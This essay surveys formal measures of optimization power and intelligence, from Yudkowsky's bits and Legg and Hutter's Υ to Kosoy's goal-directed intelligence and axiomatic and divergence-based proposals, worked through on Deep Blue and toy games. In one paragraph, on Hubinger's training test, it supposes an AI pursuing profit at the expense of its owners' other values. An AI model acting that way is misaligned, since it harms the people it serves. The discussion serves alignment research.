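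A lottery win is not evidence of skill, because skill doesn't improve a player's chance of winning, but it can be evidence of cheating. If an honest player has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and one player in ten million rigs the draw and always wins, a single win raises the odds of cheating from one in ten million to one in ten. A second win by the same player raises them to 100,000 to one in favor of cheating.

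The objection is correct about the formula, but Yudkowsky's essay also describes a fuller procedure that largely avoids it. An observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimizer, some to infer its goal and some to infer its power. The remaining observations must then fit well enough to justify these assumptions. By this test, an optimizer that always reaches 100 bits would not explain a 10-bit result.

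### Deep Blue's games

Luck can't explain how well Deep Blue played. Deep Blue was the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its score for a win depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that to win, a player has to find one of three good moves among thirty legal ones, forty times in a row. If the baseline is a random player, who would do this once in 10^40 games, a win scores about 133 bits. If the baseline is a grandmaster who would beat the same opponent in one game out of four, a win scores 2 bits.

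Yudkowsky had already told Legg that people include their own intelligence in a baseline. He thinks this also explains why they give a machine little credit for a solution that looks obvious to them, and partly explains why they say AI has made no progress.

The scores of independent games add, because the games' baseline probabilities multiply and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Two 133-bit wins therefore score 266 bits. Adding scores is exact for two wins but not always for mixed results. Suppose a win has a baseline probability of 1/1,024, and Deep Blue wins one game and loses another. Adding the scores gives 10 + 0 = 10 bits. But if we rank pairs of games by the number of wins, the baseline probability of at least one win is about 1/512, which gives about 9 bits.

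Deep Blue's total therefore grows with the number of games, and losses never reduce it. At 10 bits per win, a program that wins 1% of a million games collects 100,000 bits, while a program that wins all of its 100 games collects 1,000. The total reflects how much a system has done but is a poor measure of how well it plays.

Dividing by the number of games fixes this. Dividing by time is less helpful, as Richard Kennaway points out in a comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (MinibearRex, 2012). A rate in bits per second is proportional to a machine's clock speed, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

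Another problem is how to count the work of Deep Blue's programmers. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue has to search for good moves in every game, whereas its programmers made their effort once. People who see how to write a program that solves many problems are no more impressed by all the solutions together than by the program. So Deep Blue may have a thousand times as many bits after a thousand games as after one, even though its programmers have achieved nothing more.

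Deep Blue's score is based on the result of a game, while the programmers' score is based on the program they wrote and depends on how rare such good programs are among those they could have written. Ranking programs by quality means judging how they would play in general, so the programmers' score includes a policy-based judgment even though it measures a single achievement.

### Deep Blue's universal intelligence

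Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as an example of a very specialized agent. Its value is very high in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and its value is low elsewhere because it can only play chess, so they conclude that its Υ is very low. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people substantially reworked it.

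They even rank Deep Blue below their "basic" agent, which only keeps a table of average rewards. To see why, suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to specify chess and an opponent. Perfect play can then add at most 2^(−1,000) to Υ. If the basic agent earns 0.5 more than Deep Blue in one environment that takes 10 bits to specify, it gains 2^(−11), which is more than 10^297 times as much, so Deep Blue could not make up the difference by playing better chess.

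Deep Blue's Υ may not be "very low" on an ordinary reference machine, because Deep Blue, like the do-nothing policy, collects the rewards that some environments give to every agent. On a symmetric machine, its Υ would be exactly 0, assuming that Deep Blue chooses its moves from the board position and ignores rewards.

This ranking makes sense for a measure of generality, but such a measure could also give people lower scores than we might expect. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. They speculate that a person's Υ might not be much higher than that of some machine learning algorithms, but say that only experiments could answer the question.

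### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also requires more than optimization power, which he measures in bits. A system has to work in many domains and use few resources.

He compares Deep Blue to a bee that builds hives but no dams, or a beaver that builds dams but no hives. A human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Kasparov could also have won by kicking the computer off the table, if the rules had allowed it. That would have taken far less optimization than searching hundreds of millions of moves per second, but it would have used a chain of causes that Deep Blue couldn't model or resist.

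Natural selection, by contrast, works across many domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. Yudkowsky considers it extremely inefficient because it needs millions of real experiments to test designs, while an engineer can rule out most bad designs by thinking. To capture this difference, he suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing output by input makes little sense. He would instead describe how a system's output on each task depends on its inputs, and ask how much the output rises when one input increases. Yudkowsky agreed that his own method was naive. He gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per calculation, but he thought the second might be much better designed.

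If each random try takes one calculation, a blind search of a trillion tries will typically find a solution of about 40 bits, so the first mind does no better than guessing. Two trillion tries will typically find a solution of about 41 bits, but the second mind achieves 80 bits, which would take blind search about a trillion trillion tries.

Dividing by resources can also penalize improvement. If doubling Deep Blue's hardware raised its score from 10 bits per game to 11, its bits per unit of hardware would fall by 45%, even though Deep Blue would play better. Yudkowsky said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. Such an ordering can't compare a system that needs more memory with one that needs more time, unless someone decides how to weigh memory against time.

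### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They call adding resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent already faces them and the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines are intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

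The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would count as intelligent if it had a very high Υ. They would not care how inefficient it was, because it could still solve a huge range of problems. They do regard efficiency, meaning the most intelligence from a given amount of computation, as a key goal of AI research.

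The rat example is a good argument against dividing by resources. The claim that limits are superfluous is weaker, because the environments in Υ pause while an agent computes. A chess program that searched every continuation before moving would get full credit, but it would lose a real game on time. A limit on thinking time therefore changes which agents score well.

Legg and Hutter point out that Υ does measure one kind of efficiency: how quickly an agent learns from past data. A fast learner is "data efficient" in this sense. This addresses much of Yudkowsky's complaint about natural selection, because an agent that has to try a million designs in the environment loses the reward it could have earned in the meantime, even though Υ doesn't account for computation.

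Dividing optimization by the resources used also does little to correct for luck. A lottery winner who spent $1 achieved 19.9 bits per dollar, which looks extremely efficient. Division works better for the village idiot if the money in his account counts as a resource, because his results then look modest for such a fortune. The requirement of breadth does exclude the lottery winner, who can't expect the same success in other domains.

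### Breadth without weights

Yudkowsky's definition is much more like a policy-based measure because it includes breadth. An observer can't tell from one chess game whether Deep Blue would build a dam or stop someone from kicking it off the table. The observer has to know what the system would do in other situations, or test it in them.

But the definition doesn't specify how to combine the domains. Suppose a chess machine and a handyman achieve these scores:

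| Domain | Chess machine | Handyman |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 bits | 5 bits |
| Building a dam | 0 bits | 20 bits |
| Finding food | 0 bits | 20 bits |
| Average with equal weights | 33.3 bits | 15 bits |
| Average with a weight of 10% for chess and 45% for each of the others | 10 bits | 18.5 bits |

With equal weights, the machine that can do only one thing gets the highest score, because the number of bits it can score in its own domain is unlimited. Υ avoids this by capping the value of each environment at 1, so no environment can contribute more than its weight. Someone also has to decide what counts as one domain. Chess with a shuffled back row has 960 starting positions, and counting each as a separate domain would make a chess program look very versatile.

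Yudkowsky indicates only roughly which domains matter. He accepts that no system can optimize in all possible universes, and describes the human domain as fairly simple processes in orderly, lawful universes. This resembles the way Υ gives simple environments more weight, but he doesn't assign any numbers.

Other proposals also leave open the choice of tasks or environments. A participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* mentions a suggestion to measure how well a system achieves narrow goals across a "canonical set of environments", but adds that this is a long way from a formal definition. Legg and Hutter discuss the Turing Ratio, a proposal by Hassan Masum and colleagues to compare AI systems in pairs on many tasks, much as chess ratings compare players. Masum and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the tasks and decide how broad and important each one is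 remains an open problem. Legg and Hutter consider this one of the central problems in building any intelligence test, and call the proposal incomplete without a solution.

Another participant in the same discussion suggests putting several optimizers in a room and seeing whose goal prevails, so that nobody has to choose tasks. This assumes that the ranking is robust, so that a much stronger optimizer almost always wins. However, the winner can depend on what the contest allows. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but Kasparov would win if he were allowed to kick the computer over.

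## Measures that rank a policy's expected result

A contest ranks two players only against each other, but one can also rank a player's plan against every other plan the player could have followed. Yudkowsky suggests this in *Measuring Optimization Power* for when an observer knows the system's utility function and either knows how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome or has measured the results repeatedly. He treats devices in a similar way. A Toyota Corolla, for example, is an optimized object because it is improbably useful for reaching other goals, although people value it little for its own sake.

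The calculation has the same form as optimization power, but policies take the place of outcomes:

policy-rank score of π = −log₂ [ probability that a randomly drawn policy has an expected utility at least as high as π's ]

In the Two Coins Game, suppose the draw gives the three constant guesses equal probability. "One head" has an expected reward of 0.5, and the other two have 0.25. Only one of the three guesses, "one head" itself, does that well, so it scores log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. All three do at least as well as "no heads", so "no heads" scores 0. Luck no longer affects the score, which is the same whether the guess wins or loses.

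The investor who leaves $1,000,000 alone also scores higher than before. That choice is the best of the ten options, so it scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even in the unlucky year when the money disappears. Unfortunately, the empty box, which can only leave the money alone, also scores 3.32 bits.

Ranking policies still gives the random guesser undeserved credit. The random guesser wins a third of the time, more often than someone who always says "no heads" or always says "two heads". Only one of the three constant guesses does at least as well, so the random guesser scores 1.585 bits, the same as a player who always makes the best guess. The score depends only on a policy's rank, not on how close its expected result is to those of its neighbours.

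Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) gives a version that avoids this. It compares a system with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of the options. The system's score is −log₂ q for the largest q at which the quantilizer does at least as well as the system. (The essay gives the smallest q, but the largest must be meant, because a quantilizer never does worse with a smaller q.) A random guesser does as well as a quantilizer that picks from all three guesses, so q is 1 and the score is 0. Always guessing "one head" still scores 1.585 bits. A player who guesses "one head" half the time and "no heads" otherwise has an expected reward of 0.375. A quantilizer that picks from the best two thirds of the guesses has the same expected reward, so the player scores 0.585 bits.

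### Drawing simple policies more often

Both calculations depend on the distribution over policies. Hubinger suggests a universal prior, which gives simpler policies more weight, much as Υ does with environments. Only a complex policy can then beat most of the simple ones, so a goal that only complex policies can achieve requires more bits.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a closely related measure called "goal-directed intelligence" earlier in 2020. If we hold the utility function and the beliefs about the environment fixed for now, her score for a policy π is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π in expectation.

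This is nearly the same as the policy-rank score. A policy with a complexity of K bits has a prior probability of about 2^(−K). If the simplest policy that does well enough takes 50 bits, a random draw does well enough with probability at least about 2^(−50), so the policy-rank score is at most about 50. The score can be lower if many longer programs also do well enough. Kosoy gives both forms in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) and leaves open whether they always agree to within a constant.

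In a comment on Hubinger's essay, Kosoy remarks that, for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, Yudkowsky's measure with a universal prior is essentially goal-directed intelligence without limits on computing. This holds if the policy itself is treated as the outcome and 2^(−K) is used as the baseline probability.

The simplicity prior puts a limit on every score. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so the probability of drawing a policy that does as well as π can't be lower than the probability of drawing π. Therefore

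policy-rank score of π ≤ −log₂ (prior probability of π) ≈ K(π)

If "do nothing" takes 10 bits to specify, its policy-rank score can never exceed about 10 bits, even where inaction is the best policy. On a reference machine that makes inaction the best policy, inaction has the highest possible Υ, but no policy can score more than about 10 bits, because inaction does at least as well as any other policy.

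The limit also answers Legg's objection about the vector of zeros. Writing 100 zeros scored 997 bits of optimization power, but if the program takes 20 bits, its policy-rank score is at most about 20. Toby's two tasks also now rank in the order people would expect, because a short program can print ten million zeros, whereas a pleasant song presumably takes a much longer program.

However, a policy can be much less complex than its length suggests. One commenter on Hubinger's essay points out that someone in a very simple universe might write a policy down in a prominent place. A short program could then simulate that universe and read off the policy, even if it filled trillions of pages, so the prior would treat the policy as simple.

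### Choosing a goal without cheating

With a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, a policy-rank measure never ranks a policy above one with a higher expected reward. If the beliefs are the mixture of environments behind Υ and the goal is to collect reward, the measure keeps Υ's ranking, apart from ties, and only changes the unit from expected reward to bits. The ranking still depends on the reference machine.

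Kosoy's full definition doesn't fix the goal or the beliefs. It looks for the combination that makes the policy look most capable, then charges for how contrived that combination is. In the 2023 version, which Kosoy calls the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, the formula is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where U is a utility function, M is a universal computer that determines the prior over environments, and K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both. The minimum runs over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by the standards of U and M. (Strictly, the formula has a supremum instead of a maximum.) The 2020 version subtracts the complexity of U and a separate penalty for how far the prior lies from the universal one.

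Without these penalties, every policy could get the maximum score. For example, a policy might follow a table of a million random actions, and a utility function might reward following exactly that table. No simpler policy does as well, so the first term is about a million bits. But describing the utility function also takes about a million bits, and subtracting them cancels the first term. A policy therefore scores highly only if it is much more complex than its goal. One reader objected that any policy can be described as maximizing some reward without making its description much longer. Kosoy replied that this is why such rewards don't count in the measure.

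Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify chess and the goal of winning, and that no policy shorter than 50,000 bits plays as well as a certain program. The program's score, g, is then at least 49,000 bits. Kosoy suggests interpreting g as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

The penalty for the prior also offsets knowledge that helps in only one world. A policy that enters the right 20-digit code for one lock contains 66 bits of information that most policies lack. A prior that singles out the lock with that code incurs a penalty of about 66 bits, so the policy gains almost nothing.

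Kosoy designed this definition to address Υ's fixed goal of collecting reward and its heavy dependence on the reference machine. Changing the machine on which K is measured changes g by at most a constant. This is an improvement for scores in the thousands, but the constant can still reverse the order of two policies with similar scores.

AIXI has an infinite score, because no computable policy does as well. A machine can make it optimal to take the same action forever, as a reader shows in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, but that policy still has a low score because it is simple. The short-sighted agent on the slide gets a low score for the same reason if it only ever rests.

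The measure also suggests a policy's goal, which is the utility function that gives the policy the highest score. Kosoy doesn't expect this goal to be stable for a rock, but hopes it will be when the score is very high. The goal can't be completely unique, because a policy may still be optimal after one changes the utilities of events that follow an action it never takes. Kosoy's original conjecture about uniqueness failed for this reason.

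### Powerful programs can be short

The limit that keeps inaction's score low also applies to capable systems. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a program that approximates AIXI for a given utility function. The program needs a description of that function, a general search algorithm and a number that sets how good the approximation is. Subtracting the length of the utility function's description leaves only the descriptions of the algorithm and the number. The number can be enormous and still have a short description, because some fast-growing functions produce enormous outputs from small inputs. The program might therefore pursue its goal extremely well and still have a low score.

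Kosoy agreed and called the version without computing limits a toy model. Similarly, in that version, a short program that searches every possible continuation plays perfect chess because time doesn't matter, so Deep Blue can't score more than that program's length, however much expertise its designers put into it.

A more realistic version also counts computation. Kosoy's 2020 proposal represents a policy as a program that builds a circuit, which then chooses the actions. The policy's complexity combines the program's length, the circuit's size and memory, and the time and memory needed to build the circuit. The building time and memory correspond roughly to the resources used to train a system. Times are counted as logarithms, so searching through all n-bit strings adds about as much complexity as writing n bits into the program. For the lock, trying up to 10^20 codes adds about 66 bits,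 the same as writing the code into the program.

Complexity alone does not raise a policy's score under this measure. A random generator can easily produce a very complex policy, but Kosoy conjectures that the average score of the policies it produces would hardly exceed the generator's own complexity. If the conjecture is right, a high score is very unlikely to arise by chance.

All these versions are hard to use. The versions based on K are uncomputable, like Υ. Even an approximation would require searching for a simpler policy that does as well, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

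Hubinger wanted to use bits more narrowly, to check whether a training method is equally good at producing systems for different goals. An AI might be much better at making money for a company than at leaving the world in a good state, because money is easier to measure. If its owners give it a lot of power to pursue profit, it could do so at the expense of their other values. A training method passes Hubinger's test if the scores for different goals have a small standard deviation. Kosoy recommends correcting each score for the complexity of its goal. Otherwise, an algorithm that serves a 50-bit goal and a 500-bit goal equally well could appear about 450 bits stronger on the second, because any policy that does as well must contain the goal.

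### Six requirements that leave little choice

A different approach is to list the properties a measure should have and find the formulas that satisfy them. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried this in 2023, after *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had failed to find a satisfactory way of using utilities. They wanted to derive a measure of optimization from such a list, as Claude Shannon had done for information.

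Their measure compares the default distribution of outcomes with the distribution that results from an action. They set out six formal requirements, and average bits meet only three of them:

| Requirement | Meaning | Met by average bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in utilities or probabilities don't make the score jump | No |
| Invariance under positive scaling | Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged | Yes |
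| Invariance under translation | Adding 10 to every utility leaves the score unchanged | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0 | No |
| Strict monotonicity | An action with higher expected utility scores higher | No |
| Convex-linearity | Flipping a fair coin between two actions scores the average of their scores | Yes |

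An informal seventh requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should lead to insights that are hard to get from utilities directly, and an irrelevant detail such as an impossible terrible outcome shouldn't change it much.

Three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 show how average bits violate monotonicity. An action that makes the middle outcome certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits. Average bits also violate continuity, because the best outcome scores 1.58 bits as long as the middle one is slightly worse, but 0.58 once the middle one's utility reaches 4.

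The main result is that the six formal requirements leave only a rescaled expected utility. The proof takes three steps. By convex-linearity, an action's score must be the average of fixed scores for its possible outcomes. By strict monotonicity, these outcome scores must rank every gamble as the utilities do, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that this is possible only if the scores equal the utilities multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The constant must make the default distribution score 0. What remains is

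score = (expected utility after the action − default expected utility) / scale

where the scale is a positive number that may depend on the default distribution and the utilities. For example, it could be the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. In the Two Coins Game, with random guessing as the default, "one head" then scores 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17, and "no heads" scores 1/4 − 1/3, or about −0.08.

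A formula of this kind fixes several earlier problems. An idle system averages zero, harmful actions score below zero, and an outcome close to the best gets nearly full credit. But the score isn't in bits and adds little to expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider the result moderately strong evidence that no measure can satisfy all seven requirements, though they allow that an unusual choice of scale might still be interesting.

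A formula like this can be useful even if it is uninteresting. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness in language models with a ratio of the same form, using the random policy as the default.

One critic questioned whether higher expected utility should mean more optimization. Someone who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, yet the robbery seems harder to pull off. A respondent in the same discussion accepted this view as reasonable but had the opposite intuition, that only useful optimization deserves credit. The requirements of zero and monotonicity are based on the respondent's view, while Yudkowsky's bits are closer to the critic's.

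### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. The proposal starts with a measure of disturbance, which is how much an action changes the world regardless of any goal. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action's. An action that changes a great deal for a small benefit scores low, because a much smaller disturbance could have done as well.

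MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of disturbance. For the default distribution p and another distribution p′, it is

D(p ‖ p′) = sum of p(x) · log₂ [ p(x) / p′(x) ] over all outcomes x

If an action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest D(p ‖ p′) among distributions p′ that do at least as well as the action. If it lowers expected utility, its score is the negative of the smallest divergence from the action's own distribution to any distribution at least as good as the default.

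In the Two Coins Game, the default chance of winning is 1/3, and "one head" raises it to 1/2. The score is

(1/3) · log₂ (2/3) + (2/3) · log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.082 bits

"No heads" lowers the chance to 1/4. Getting back to 1/3 takes a disturbance of 0.024 bits, so the score is −0.024. Random guessing changes nothing, so it scores 0.

The example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 shows why the formula uses the smallest disturbance. Making the middle outcome certain changes the default distribution drastically. But giving the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 produces the same expected utility, 3, and is only 0.138 bits away from the default, so the action's score is 0.138 bits.

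This measure meets the first five requirements in the table. It violates convex-linearity: a player who flips a coin to choose between "one head" and "no heads" wins with probability 3/8 and scores 0.005 bits, although the scores for the two choices average 0.029 bits. As a result, the measure doesn't assign a score to any single outcome, such as a particular win. It judges actions by their expected results, so it is no longer outcome-based, but it still requires a default distribution.

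It also treats success and failure very differently. If the tidying robot succeeds 99% of the time in a room that has a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy by default, it scores 6.63 bits. Lowering the default chance to one in a million raises the score only to 6.64 bits, but raising the robot's reliability to 99.9% raises it to about 10. A robot that never fails has an infinite score, because no finite disturbance makes an uncertain success certain. So when success is rare by default, this score mostly measures reliability, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure how rare success was.

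Swapping the two distributions in the divergence would largely restore the earlier meaning. The robot that succeeds 99% of the time would then score 10.8 bits in the first room and 19.7 in the second. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that other measures of disturbance are possible, and the choice of measure affects the scores.

The investor example, by contrast, shows that the measure penalizes foolish choices heavily but gives no credit for avoiding them. Leaving the money alone scores 0 because it is the default. Picking one of the nine schemes scores −6.64 bits because it turns a 99% chance of keeping the money into a certain loss.

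### Growth in expected utility

Alex Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) had already tried to replace the ordering with expected utility. Altair objected that bits measure neither the gains a system misses nor the disasters it avoids. Two systems may reach results equally far up their rankings even if only one of them could have done vastly better.

Altair considered how expected utility changes from moment to moment and wanted two properties. The score should be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls, and constant optimization power should produce exponential growth, because optimizers tend to use their gains to get further gains. The plain rate of change lacks the second property. Dividing it by expected utility gives exponential growth, but also gives a positive score when a negative expected utility falls even lower. Altair therefore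 tentatively proposed

optimization power = rate of change of expected utility / |expected utility|

If expected utility is 100 and rises by 5 a year, the score is 0.05, like an interest rate of 5%.

The flaw is that adding the same amount to every utility changes the score. With 1,000 added to every utility, the same improvement scores about 0.0045, although the system's preferences have not changed. If the current expected utility is zero, the formula divides by zero. An equivalent formula for single actions meets every requirement in the table except invariance under translation.

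Altair saw the problem and argued that utility might have a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources and can't do anything. This adds an assumption to ordinary utility theory. A system's resources also needn't correspond to how much it values the state of the world, since a rich person could still think the world is terrible.

One commenter would use the plain rate of change, because exponential gains ought to require growing power. Another suggested subtracting the average expected utility of the agent's options and dividing by their standard deviation, so that the score doesn't depend on where the zero of utility is set. In the Two Coins Game, "one head" then scores 1.41 and "no heads" scores −0.71. This measure is still a rescaled expected utility, which the later theorem does not rule out. Altair objected to using random output as a baseline because it can be destructive.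 A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, so a parked car would look like an optimizer by comparison.

The next table compares the formulas on the Two Coins Game and the two actions from the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The "Altair" row uses the single-action version. "Rescaled gain" divides the change in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

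| Measure | "One head" | "No heads" | A certain 3 | Even chance of 0 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bits | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Rescaled gain | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Garrabrant | 0.082 | −0.024 | 0.138 | −0.020 |
| Altair | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.29 | −0.14 |

Average bits is the only measure that ranks the worse gamble higher and gives a positive score to the guess that does worse than chance. The other three give scores with the same signs and rank each pair of actions the same way, so choosing between them changes only the size of the score. The scores in Altair's row also depend on setting the worst outcome's value to zero. If losing the Two Coins Game were worth 1 and winning 2, "one head" would score 0.125 instead of 0.50.

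Altair has since returned to orderings, but these also cause problems when a system acts over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains that ranks can't be averaged over the steps of an episode. One can only select the state at a particular rank, such as the worst or the middle one. Judging an agent by its worst state would favour the agent that lets things deteriorate least, even if it achieves nothing afterwards.

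### Predicting the policy

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, rather than measuring bits of improbability or gains in utility. They model the system as a network of causes and effects, mark which variables are decisions and which determine utility, and find the greatest predictive accuracy that the assumption allows. When the goal is unknown, the method also works with a class of possible utility functions.

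The score measures how much assuming that the player wants to win improves predictions of their actions, compared with treating every action as equally likely. A player who always says "one head" scores 1.585 bits, because the assumption raises the predicted probability of this guess from 1/3 to 1. A random guesser scores 0, because knowing the goal doesn't help predict the guesses. The policy-rank score over the three constant guesses gave both players 1.585 bits.

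This is close to Yudkowsky's test for attributing preferences, which requires that mentioning a goal shorten the description of what a system does. It still can't distinguish the investor from the empty box when they face the same ten options once. We would expect someone who wants to keep the money to leave it alone, so both score 3.32 bits.
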